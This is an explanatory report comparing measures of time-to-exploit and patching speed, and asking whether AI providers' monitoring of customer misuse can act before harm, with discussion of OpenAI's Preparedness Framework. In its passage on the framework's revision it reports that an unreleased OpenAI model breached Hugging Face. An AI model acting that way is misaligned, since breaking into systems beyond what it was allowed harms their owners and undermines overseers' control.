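# Time-to-Exploit, Patching Speed and the Monitoring of AI Models After Release

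## What the question is and the terms it needs

Software vendors repair security flaws by releasing patches, which correct the faulty code. Time-to-exploit is the time from the disclosure of a flaw, or the release of its patch, to the first known attack that uses the flaw. Attackers often need only days, while the organizations that run the software commonly need weeks or months to install the patch. In the meantime, attackers can break into systems through flaws that already have a patch.

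AI models that read and write code may shorten the time attackers need to exploit a software flaw. In *SoK*, a survey of published evidence that is not yet peer reviewed, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) note that AI laboratories warn of exploits appearing within hours of a fix. They compare this warning with a decade of public records and find that the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack have not changed noticeably so far.

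Companies that provide AI models also monitor how customers use them and can cut off a customer who is preparing an attack. Whether they can do so before the damage happens depends on how several lengths of time compare, and each needs an exact definition.

### The life of one vulnerability

The following example is invented, and its dates illustrate the terms, not measured averages. A small company sells a file-sharing program that several thousand organizations run on their own servers.

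On 1 March an independent researcher discovers that the program sometimes sends files without requiring a password. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow. The researcher builds a proof of concept, a demonstration that triggers the flaw. A proof of concept may do much less than an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The flaw is a zero-day from 1 March, because someone outside the vendor knows of it and no patch exists.

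On 3 March the researcher reports the flaw to the vendor, and the two agree on an embargo, under which both keep it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. The limit is usually 90 days, according to Lbath and colleagues, after which the details become public. An embargo works only if nobody else finds the flaw before it ends. One estimate they cite suggests that this has long been likely, with outsiders rediscovering about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If AI tools raise that rate, a 90-day embargo will protect fewer people.

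The vendor confirms the report, then writes and tests a correction. This takes time because the correction must remove the cause without breaking the program. In one study in the same survey, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. The vendor releases its patch on 12 May. The 70 days since the report are the time-to-fix. A CVE record appears the same day. This public entry gives a disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that everyone who discusses the flaw means the same one.

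The zero-day is now an N-day, a public vulnerability for which the vendor has released a patch, but which remains open on every system without that patch. The patch gap, the period when a fix is public but many systems do not have it, has also begun.

On 15 May someone finishes a working exploit. On 18 May an attacker uses it to copy an accounting firm's files, in the first known attack. On 20 May CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of attack. A hospital that runs the program installs the patch on 16 June. By then its server has had a known flaw for 35 days, including 29 days after the first known attack.

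Time-to-exploit can also be negative. If a criminal group had found the flaw on its own and attacked on 20 April, the time-to-exploit would be minus 22 days, and no customer could have prevented that first attack by patching faster.

### Why a patch helps attackers

Before 12 May, an attacker would have had to search the whole program for a flaw that might not be there. The patch narrows the search, because anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them to find the code the vendor repaired. A skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the repair.

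A vendor can keep its announcement vague, but it cannot send customers the patch without sending them the changed code. Holding the patch back does not solve the problem, because every customer then stays vulnerable to anyone who finds the flaw independently. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers can install the fix before it tells anyone.

Turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit has taken scarce skill. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a 2017 finding by Ablon and Bogart that this step took about three weeks on average. They argue that a shortage of people with this skill has limited the number of attacks more than any shortage of weak targets. Many organizations run old software, have few security staff, and put off installing patches. On this account, these organizations have escaped attack partly because attackers lacked the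 time to target them. AI would then do harm both by making each attack cheaper and by making it happen sooner. This is a forecast based on the economics of attack, and it can be tested against records of real attacks.

### The three durations

Suppose also that on 13 May the person who wrote the exploit began using a commercial AI model for the work, and that the provider noticed and closed the account on 21 May.

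| Duration | Starts when | Ends when | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-exploit | the vendor releases the patch, or the flaw becomes public | the first known exploitation occurs | 6 days |
| Time-to-patch | the vendor releases the patch | an organization installs it on its own systems | 35 days, for the hospital |
| Monitoring delay | the misuse of the AI model begins | the provider has stopped it | 8 days |

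Time-to-exploit and time-to-patch start from the same date here, so subtracting one from the other gives the 29 days for which the hospital stayed unpatched after the first known attack. Monitoring delay is counted from the start of the misuse instead, so comparing it directly with the 6-day time-to-exploit would mislead. The attack came 5 days after the misuse began. The provider's monitoring delay was 8 days, which was 3 days too late for the accounting firm.

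The ban on 21 May was later still when measured from the completion of the exploit on 15 May, two days into the misuse. Closing an account does not remove an exploit the attacker already has, so the ban helps the hospital only if the attacker still needs the model, for example to adapt the exploit to other servers or sort through stolen files. A provider therefore has to act before the attacker stops depending on the model, which can happen well before there is a first victim.

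### Watching a model after release

Companies such as OpenAI run their models on computers they control. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, and the company can inspect both. Post-deployment monitoring means watching how a released model is used in order to find and respond to misuse. No provider can monitor an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download its parameters and run it where the developer can't see the requests or answers.

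Blocking means that an automated check reads a request or the model's answer and stops it immediately. Providers also use records to find misuse afterwards. Software flags an account, an investigator reviews the account's activity, and the provider closes the account or calls the police. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous model abilities, describes an intermediate arrangement in which software blocks what it can and passes other unsafe requests to a person for review and approval.

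A successful block leaves no monitoring delay, but a single request gives little context for deciding whether to block it. An administrator deciding how urgently to install a patch and someone preparing an attack may use identical words to ask what the patch changed. A pattern across many requests is better evidence, but the misuse continues while the pattern forms.

Monitoring delay has to start with the misuse itself, not with the first alert. Companies' own targets may start later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for instance, describes a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the company's system surfacing a concern. That target applies to a system for internal training and testing, not for customers' misuse.

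### What a developer can leave until after release

Before releasing a model, a developer decides which risks to test for and guard against. Regulators make much the same decision when they set conditions for release. Neither can assess every risk fully beforehand. OpenAI regards any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better tools and techniques for eliciting them. Developers therefore have to learn about some risks after release. Leaving a risk until then is reasonable only if the harm arrives slowly enough for someone to stop it, or if someone can undo it.

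OpenAI handles the risk of manipulation of public opinion largely by monitoring its models after release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, argues that this suits many such risks better than testing before release. For cyberattacks, the framework sets capability tiers, and OpenAI tests models against them before deployment.

Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, does make speed and reversibility a formal test. OpenAI reserves its fullest treatment, with capability thresholds and safeguards that must be in place before release, for what it calls Tracked Categories. A risk has to meet five criteria to qualify:

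- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model's ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
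- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticizes the fifth criterion, tracing it to an earlier proposal by Meta and fearing that it postpones work on dangers until too late. The blogger accepts its logic for harms that people can deal with after they start, but gives persuasion by AI, which OpenAI had just moved out of the framework, as an example of a harm that might not be like that. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, assigns persuasion to usage rules and investigations of misuse. The blogger could find no technical ground for the move except the fifth criterion, although OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm. Either way, the objection is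 fair, because a developer who applies the criterion must judge in advance, with little experience, whether a harm will be reversible.

OpenAI treats cybersecurity as a Tracked Category, which means it counts the worst cyber harms as immediate or impossible to remedy. It sets two capability thresholds for the category. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. One way a model can reach "Critical" is by being able to find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

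Monitoring may still have a part in the cyber case, because the bar for severity is very high, at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that closes a hospital for a week falls far below that bar, and most intrusions through a patch gap probably do too. The fifth criterion does not settle how fast these smaller harms arrive or whether anyone can repair them.

OpenAI accepts monitoring as a possible ground for release, even for severe harm. A developer following the framework must address each plausible route from misuse to severe harm with at least one of three claims: that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that the people with access will not misuse it, or that monitors will stop misusers "within an acceptable time frame", before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. OpenAI does not say how long that time frame is. For attacks on N-days, the time between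 a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes gives some idea of what the limit would have to be.

A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gives the optimistic answer. It argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when customers reach a model through its provider, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse does, and the provider can then withdraw the model. This assumes the provider has time to act between the two. If an attacker can go from a first trial to thousands of victims before anyone reviews the account, the provider will be too late to prevent the large-scale misuse. The argument also doesn't apply to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

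OpenAI is revising the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after signs that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical cyber threshold. No replacement appears to have come out by early November. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which gave Astra that rating on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. On 5 November the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. So the five criteria of 2025 seem to remain in force for now.

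The judgement requires knowing how long attackers take to exploit a flaw and how long organizations take to install the patch, then estimating how AI changes each of these times. The results can then be compared with the monitoring delay to see which harms a provider could still stop.

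## Reading the figures for time-to-exploit

Several security companies and researchers measure time-to-exploit, but they measure it differently, so their results can seem to conflict without being wrong. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average about a week before the patch was released. In CISA's KEV catalogue, the typical gap between a flaw's CVE record and its listing has stayed at a few days since 2022. These two measurements start and stop at different events and cover different flaws.

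### The main series

Mandiant averages the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. The estimate for 2025 comes from Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which introduces the company's annual report, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. The values for 2018 and 2024 come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and the value for 2023 comes from Lbath and colleagues.

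Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created the website Zero Day Clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*. The site measures the time from the appearance of a CVE record to the earliest exploit in the collections it draws on. Some of those collections list attacks and others hold exploit code, so the earliest exploit may be an attack or a piece of code. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reproduces the site's data as of 1 July 2026.

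VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, about three times as long as CISA's. Its main figure is the percentage of newly exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day the CVE record appeared. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives those for the first half of 2026.

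Lbath and colleagues count the days from a flaw's CVE record to its KEV listing. They include only listings that came within 90 days of the record, and only records with at least 104 days of follow-up, so that flaws from every year have the same time to reach the catalogue. Rapid7, another security company, also uses KEV listing as the end point.

| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Values |
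|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean | patch release | first observed attack | flaws with an observed attack | 63 days (2018), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), about −7 (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock, median | CVE record | first exploit in the site's sources | 3,549 flaws with an exploit, by year of CVE record | 771 days (2018), 68 (2021), 5.3 (2023), 0 (2025 and 2026 so far) |
| Rapid7, median | publication of the flaw | KEV listing | flaws in the KEV catalogue | a fall from 8.5 days to 5 |
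| VulnCheck, share exploited on or before CVE publication | CVE record | first evidence of attack | 884 flaws first exploited in 2025, 495 in the first half of 2026 | 23.6% (2024), 29.0% (2025), 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Lbath and colleagues, median | CVE record | KEV listing | flaws listed within 90 days of their record | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |

Mandiant's mean and the Clock's median fell steeply. VulnCheck's share rose in 2025 and dropped back to about its 2024 level. The KEV measurement by Lbath and colleagues shows no trend, and the share of flaws listed on or before the day of the CVE record also stayed between 24% and 30% a year. Their figures for 2026 cover records published up to mid-July. Rapid7's fall of three and a half days is about as large as the spread between the yearly medians of Lbath and colleagues.

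### Ten vulnerabilities and three answers

The ten vulnerabilities in the next table are invented. The table gives the date the vendor released each patch and shows every other event in days from that date, so −140 means 140 days before the patch.

| Flaw | Patch released | CVE record | Public exploit code | First attack | KEV listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 January | 0 | 14 | −140 | 0 |
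| B | 11 February | 0 | 0 | −80 | 2 |
| C | 4 March | 0 | 2 | −30 | 0 |
| D | 18 March | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 8 April | 6 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| F | 22 April | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| G | 6 May | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| H | 20 May | 0 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| I | 3 June | 0 | 0 | 20 | 27 |
| J | 10 June | 0 | 100 | 130 | 134 |

Mandiant defines time-to-exploit as the mean time from patch to first attack. The three attacks that came before a patch add up to −250 days and the other seven to 180 days. The total is −70 days, so the mean over all ten is −7 days.

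We can also measure the time from the CVE record to the first public exploit code and take the median, which is the middle value when the times are sorted. Flaw E's code appeared five days before its record. The method that Zero Day Clock published early on treats negative times as zero for the median, so E counts as 0. The ten values are then 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 9, 14 and 100, and the median is 1 day.

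The definition that Lbath and colleagues use excludes flaw J because CISA listed it more than 90 days after its record. The other nine flaws took 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 27 days from record to listing, with a median of 5 days.

So the same ten flaws have a time-to-exploit of −7, 1 or 5 days. VulnCheck's percentage would be 40, since attackers were using A, B, C and E by the day of the CVE record. E counts only because its record was late, as its vendor had released the patch three days before the attack.

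### Why some series fall and others stay flat

Attackers sometimes start using a flaw years after it becomes public. A flaw from 2018 has had eight years for that to happen, but one from this spring has had only a few months. If an analyst groups flaws by the year of their CVE record and counts every attack to date, exploitation will look faster in recent years even when attackers have not changed. In the invented example, the attack on flaw J comes on 18 October. An analyst who calculated the mean on 30 June would count only the other nine attacks and get −22 days. In November, the mean for all ten would be −7 days.

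The 90-day limit removes this distortion, and a similar calculation without the limit helps show how much it matters. Mayoral-Vilches measured the interval from CVE record to listing in the European Union Vulnerability Database, which the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA runs. Of its 1,632 exploited flaws, 1,628 were also in CISA's catalogue, so this is nearly the same list that Lbath and colleagues used. The start and end events are also the same. Yet the median falls, from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022, 5 for 2023 and single digits after that. The main difference is that Mayoral-Vilches sets no limit, so a flaw published in 2022 and listed in 2025 counts as three years. Most of the fall since 2022 therefore probably occurs because the newer flaws have not had time to be listed late.

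Listing dates can also overstate time-to-exploit for the earliest years. CISA opened its catalogue in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers used in 2018 could not be listed until years later, however fast the attack had been. If CISA had opened its catalogue on 31 December of the invented year and listed all ten flaws that day, the median time from record to listing would be 257 days instead of less than a week, even though the attack dates had not changed.

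Mayoral-Vilches recognizes this and bases no claims on flaws published before the catalogue existed. But the catalogue opened in November 2021, so those flaws include most of the ones published that year. The 202-day figure is therefore a poor starting point for a trend.

VulnCheck avoids the problem of unfinished years by grouping flaws by when evidence of an attack first appeared, but this creates another problem by mixing old and new flaws. Garrity reports that the median time from CVE record to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and takes this as a sign that exploitation is getting faster. The counts in the full version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), suggest another reason. The share of flaws with evidence of attack before the CVE record or within 31 days after it barely changed, from 38% (336 of 884) in 2025 to 39% (191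 of 495) in the first half of 2026. The share that had been public for more than a year fell from 36% to 30%. Attacks on new flaws came no sooner, and the median fell because old flaws made up a smaller share of those newly exploited.

Measuring from the CVE record instead of the patch also matters, as flaw E shows. Garrity uses the record's date because that is often when defenders learn of a flaw. The date is reasonable for judging how much warning they had, but it does not show whether they had a patch to install. The public databases do not show this either. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) points out that the KEV catalogue, the CVE programme and the NVD (the US government's database of vulnerabilities) do not track whether a flaw was a zero-day.

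Time-to-exploit also depends on which event ends the count. Public exploit code may appear without any attack, and attackers may use unpublished code. Lbath and colleagues measured the time to each event separately. The median time to public exploit code was 1 to 2 days after the record in each year from 2020 to 2025, and 5 days in 2026. This increase is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were producing large numbers of quick public exploits.

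KEV listing is also an imperfect end event, because CISA gives the date it added a flaw, not the date of the first attack. If attackers cut their time from three days to three hours while CISA still needed several days to confirm the evidence, the median time to listing would hardly move. The flat result is good evidence against a slowdown or speed-up of weeks, but it cannot rule out a change of hours or a few days. The 90-day limit also hides any change among slow attacks. If attackers began to use old flaws after 100 days instead of 400, those flaws would still fall outside the count.

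### How to read a negative mean

Kutscher takes the estimate of −7 days to mean that exploitation before a patch is now routine, while Help Net Security writes that exploitation on average begins before a patch is available. The second statement is correct for the mean, but readers can easily mistake it for a description of the typical flaw. In the invented example, the mean is also −7 days, but seven of the ten attacks came after the patch.

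A few long-running zero-days are enough to produce such a result. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2012 study that found zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. If just under 4 in every 100 exploited flaws were zero-days of that length, and the rest had a mean of 5 days (Mandiant's value for 2023), the overall mean would be −7 days. The mean could therefore fall from 5 to −7 without any attacker becoming quicker at using a published patch.

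The lists of exploited flaws give a better idea of how common early attacks are. VulnCheck's share was between 23% and 29% in the last three counts, and the KEV share was between 24% and 30%. So for about three quarters of the exploited flaws, the first evidence of attack or the listing came after the CVE record. Some of those flaws will have been attacked earlier without anyone noticing, so the VulnCheck and KEV shares are minimum estimates.

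Patching can still help when the mean is negative. Help Net Security reports that the three flaws exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Attackers kept using at least two of them after patches were available. At least two groups attacked Microsoft SharePoint servers before a patch existed, and three more attacked them after the patches came out in late July. Several espionage groups exploited the SAP flaw after SAP fixed it in April. Customers who installed those patches promptly were too late to stop the first attackers but could still keep out later ones.

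Mandiant's mean doesn't isolate the patch gap, because it combines how often attackers find and use flaws on their own with how quickly they exploit flaws that a patch has revealed. If attackers find and use more flaws on their own, the mean can fall below zero even when they are exploiting patched flaws no faster than before. The N-days alone are a better guide to how quickly an organization has to patch. In the invented table these are D to J, and their median is 8 days. An organization that installed every patch within a week would have been ahead of the first known attack on four of those seven.

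### The dispute over the Zero Day Clock

The most detailed published criticism of the Clock is *Zero Day Clock* by Jericho (2026), a blogger who works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database. Jericho likes the idea of the project but thinks its chart mainly shows skewed data. Jericho has an interest in the matter because VulnDB competes with the Clock's sources, but readers can check most of the objections.

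Zero Day Clock defined time-to-exploit in two ways. Its main page described the gap between "CVE disclosure and confirmed exploitation", while another page described the time from public disclosure until an exploit becomes available. As Jericho says, these definitions refer to four different events. The method has also changed. According to an early version of the site's explanation, the makers counted the first proof of concept on the code-sharing platform GitHub as an exploit, but they later excluded those. Figures quoted at different times may therefore rest on different rules.

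Another objection concerns the start date. A CVE record does not contain the date a flaw became public, and it can appear much later. Jericho cites a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 but has an identifier from 1999. When the record is late, an attack on a flaw that was already public looks like a zero-day. This may be part of the reason why the Clock showed 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB only 89. The difference matters a great deal for the median, which is zero once more than half of a year's flaws count as zero-days, whatever happened to the rest. The Clock's data for 2024 contained about 620 flaws by July 2026, and 320 is roughly half of them.

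Late records would lower the figures for every year, though. They could produce a falling trend only if they became more common over time, and Jericho does not show that they did. The objection about early years could explain more of the fall. Few organizations kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. For years, intrusion-detection systems had used general signatures not tied to a CVE identifier, so someone had to match old attacks to flaws later. Many early attacks will be missing from the data or have a date that is too late. Jericho dates the start of CISA's catalogue to October 2022 and Mayoral-Vilches dates it to November 2021, but the argument holds with either date.

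Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a company that sells an AI defence system for robots, does not mention the blog post but answers much of it. The paper accepts that the data cover only exploited flaws, that the dates mean different things in different sources, and that a median of exactly zero is partly a result of rounding to whole days. But it notes that the median falls in a similar way in the European database, which measures the time to a listing rather than to the first public exploit. It concludes that the direction and rough size of the fall are sound, but that the exact figures below one day are not.

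This reply is only partly convincing. The European comparison shows that the choice of end date does not by itself produce the fall. It does not address the complaint about start dates, because both calculations begin with the CVE record. It also helps little with the early years, for which both datasets rely on evidence mostly gathered later. The two datasets are not independent either, as Mayoral-Vilches says in correcting an earlier description of them as wholly separate. The paper also contains the confusion Jericho objected to, since it states that exploitation of the median exploited flaw of 2025 "was observed no later than disclosure" but elsewhere describes the end event as the first public exploit.

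The flat KEV result supports the critic for the years since 2022, but Mandiant's mean is the better guide to earlier years. The mean measures time to the observed attack itself, so the opening of CISA's catalogue cannot explain why it fell from 63 days to 5. Time-to-exploit probably did fall between 2018 and 2023, but by far less than the drop from 771 days to 5 that the Clock shows.

The Clock's forecasts deserve even less weight. Its makers fit a curve of the form *a* · e^(−*b*(year − 2018)) to the yearly medians, where *a* is the starting level and *b* sets how fast the curve falls. The curve has an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounts for 98% of the variation between years. But nearly all of that variation lies in the first few years, when the medians were in the hundreds of days, so the curve can miss the recent values badly and still have a high R². According to Mayoral-Vilches, the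 curve doesn't reach a median of one day until 2028, although the data had already reached zero in 2025.

Press reports have mostly used the mean for the current year, which changes from month to month. It was 1.6 days when Jericho wrote in March 2026. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* put it at under 20 hours but warned that the figure might not be as relevant as it seems. By 1 July it was about three hours, from a sample of roughly 73 flaws. A flaw published in 2026 can be in that sample only if its exploit appeared within months, so the mean was bound to be low. Tom's Hardware attributed the fall since 2021 to AI and described the figure as the time from a flaw's discovery to its exploitation, which is not what the Clock measures.

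### What came before AI, and how few flaws attackers use

Most of the fall happened too early for AI to have caused it. Mandiant's mean dropped by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. The Clock's median had fallen from 771 days to about 5 by then. Mayoral-Vilches dates the first AI systems that could exploit known flaws in real software to April 2024, and Lbath and colleagues date the first zero-day reports by an AI agent to the same year.

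The remaining drop in Mandiant's figure is 12 days, from 5 in 2023 to −7 in 2025. Attackers had access to AI for much of this time, but Kutscher does not think breaches in 2025 were the direct result of AI, and attributes the great majority of successful break-ins to human and systemic failures. More zero-days, or zero-days exploited for longer before a patch, would be enough to explain the drop. None of this shows how AI can affect the time between patch and exploit, which laboratory tests measure more directly.

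Nearly all flaws have no known attacks, and all of these series leave them out. Using the Clock's data, Mayoral-Vilches puts the exploited share of all CVEs at about 1.5%, falling to under 1%. According to Jericho, VulnCheck's list had 4,621 entries in March 2026. Dividing that by the more than 300,000 CVE records from the past decade that Lbath and colleagues worked with also gives about 1.5%. With VulnDB's longer list, the share is around 2%. The dates and periods do not match exactly, so these are only rough estimates.

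VulnCheck also publishes a ratio that people could mistake for this share. Garrity divides the number of flaws first exploited in a half-year by the number of CVE records published in the same half-year. The ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The exploited flaws may be of any age, so this is not the proportion of new flaws that attackers will eventually use. The ratio fell recently because CVE records grew by 45% in six months while newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years later, so more of the 2026 flaws may still be exploited.

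The true share of flaws that attackers exploit must be higher than any of these figures, because some attacks go unseen and no list includes all the flaws known to be exploited. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys and saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws in its count for early 2026, but only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue. Even if the lists miss half of all exploited flaws, attackers have used no more than about one flaw in 25.

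An organization could therefore safely ignore most flaws if it knew which ones attackers would choose, but the usual forecasts are not accurate enough. EPSS, a widely used score, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw. Mayoral-Vilches found that 42% of the flaws in the European data that reached the list within a day of publication had a score below 10%. An organization that put off patching low-scoring flaws would have delayed fixing many of those that attackers exploited fastest.

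## Measuring patching time and what stays exposed

Because nobody can reliably predict which flaws attackers will choose, an organization has to patch most of the flaws in its systems quickly. Few manage it, but estimates of how far they fall behind vary widely. Published median times to patch flaws in the KEV catalogue range from 9 to 87 days. A median also doesn't show how many systems are still unpatched on the day a new exploit is ready, which is what matters most to the attacker who has it.

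### The published figures

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the more than 13,000 organizations in the patching data fully patched 26% of the KEV flaws they had, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

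Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. The median organization had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before. AI probably played little part in this, since Verizon (2026) notes in its announcement that the data predate the latest advances in AI models.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives a more detailed account, based on more than a billion records from 2022 to 2025, each tracking one flaw on one machine. Qualys sells vulnerability scanning and automated patching, and it contributed data to Verizon's report. For machines that eventually got the patch, the median time to patch in 2025 was 13 days from the flaw's KEV listing, or 9 days from when a scanner first detected the flaw on the machine.

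The credit-rating agency Moody's reports much longer patching times, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The median is 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have used and 107 days for all others. The data come from Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security largely by scanning their internet-connected systems. They date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Moody's warns that patching times may have changed since February.

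| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys, from detection | a scanner finds the flaw on a machine | that machine has the patch | 9 days |
| Qualys, from listing | CISA lists the flaw | that machine has the patch | 13 days |
| Verizon | the organization detects the flaw | the organization has fully patched it | 43 days |
| Moody's, exploited flaws | disclosure of the flaw | Bitsight's data show it as fixed | 87 days |
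| Moody's, other flaws | disclosure of the flaw | Bitsight's data show it as fixed | 107 days |

### Why the medians differ

Measured patching time depends heavily on which start and end dates are chosen. In an invented example, a company has ten servers with the same flaw. The vendor discloses the flaw and releases a patch on 1 April, CISA lists it on 7 April, and the company's scanner finds it on 11 April. The company patches three servers on 15 April, three on 20 April, two on 5 May and the last two on 24 May.

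The median server gets its patch on 20 April, 9 days after detection, 13 days after the listing and 19 days after disclosure. But the company does not finish patching the flaw until 24 May, 43 days after detection and 53 days after disclosure. The same company can therefore match both Qualys figures and Verizon's, even though one of these figures is almost five times as long as another.

Starting the count at disclosure adds only ten days in this example, so it does not explain all of Moody's 87 days. The organizations measured also differ. Qualys has data on customers who bought a product for finding flaws, and they probably patch faster than most. Bitsight mainly sees internet-facing equipment, which includes some of the slowest systems to patch. Moody's also seems to count flaws that are still open, since Poireault writes that half of the exploited flaws remain unfixed after three months.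 Qualys leaves open flaws out of its medians, which makes patching look faster.

Organizations give priority to the more dangerous flaws. Moody's found that they patched exploited flaws 20 days sooner than others. Companies that Moody's rates took a median of roughly 59 days to patch flaws used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, according to a Moody's executive cited in Red Sky Alliance's *Poor Cyber Hygiene Can Hurt Your Credit Rating*.

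### How a 43-day median fits with 26% fully patched

Verizon's two results, a median patching time of 43 days and only 26% of KEV flaws fully patched, seem to contradict each other. If the median covered all KEV flaws, organizations would have fully patched half of them within 43 days. Some flaws will have been too recent for anyone to finish patching, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the low total. At a steady pace with a 43-day median, organizations would fully patch 26% within 19 days, and most flaws in a year's data have had longer than that.

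The 43-day figure therefore probably covers only the flaws that organizations finished patching. If so, they fully patched just 13% of all their KEV flaws within 43 days of detecting them, half of the 26% they finished patching.

The 26% is so low partly because a flaw counts as patched only once an organization has patched every affected machine. In the Qualys data for 2025, organizations had closed 91% of all cases by the end of the observation period, counting each machine separately. Suppose every machine had a 91% chance of getting the patch, independently of the others. An organization with 14 affected machines would then patch all of them only 27% of the time, since 0.91^14 is about 0.27. Real failures are not independent, because unpatched machines tend to be in the same neglected parts of a network, but the calculation shows that 91% and 26% can both be correct.

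SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity* reports that organizations with more than 10,000 employees have significantly more unpatched KEV flaws, which Moody's attributes to the number of systems they run.

One overlooked machine can be enough for an attacker. Murphy and Stone describe the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, which learned in March of a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. Its staff began patching at once and finished within days, but they missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax would have looked fast in a count of patched machines but would have been listed as a failure in a count of fully patched flaws.

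A median that covers only finished cases can also stay flat while a larger share of cases remains open. In the Qualys data, the median time from detection was 9 days in both 2024 and 2025, and the mean fell from 32.0 to 23.6 days, but the share of cases still open 28 days after the KEV listing rose from 27% to 35%. Qualys concludes that organizations worked as fast as before but had more to patch. The falling mean is weak evidence for this because it excludes open cases, so it would also fall if organizations left more of the hard cases open.

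Qualys's figures for the first week after detection are better evidence because they also count cases that are still open. The share still open seven days after detection rose only slightly, from 58.3% to 60.2%. The share still open seven days after the KEV listing rose more, from 60.0% to 68.1%. Much of the extra delay in the first week therefore seems to have come before the scanners detected the flaws.

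### Laptops, servers, firewalls and factories

Patching speed depends heavily on the type of system. Qualys examined 52 exploited flaws for which it had complete attack dates. Organizations patched employees' computers and the programs on them fastest, with a median consistently under 14 days, because they already had automatic ways to distribute patches. This group includes web browsers, many of which update themselves.

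Servers and network equipment took months:

| System | Flaw | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers running Java applications | Spring4Shell | 49 days | 266 days |
| Backup servers | a Veeam flaw that exposes credentials | 116 days | 196 days |
| Application servers | a flaw in Oracle WebLogic | 125 days | 242 days |
| Routers and switches | a flaw in Cisco IOS XE | 232 days | 263 days |

Qualys attributes these delays to manual updates, the cost of downtime, and rules that allow changes only at set hours. Updating a router or firewall can cut off everyone who connects through it, so organizations put it off, even though attackers can often reach these devices directly from the internet. The mean patching time for Spring4Shell is far above the median because a minority of servers took much longer to patch than the rest.

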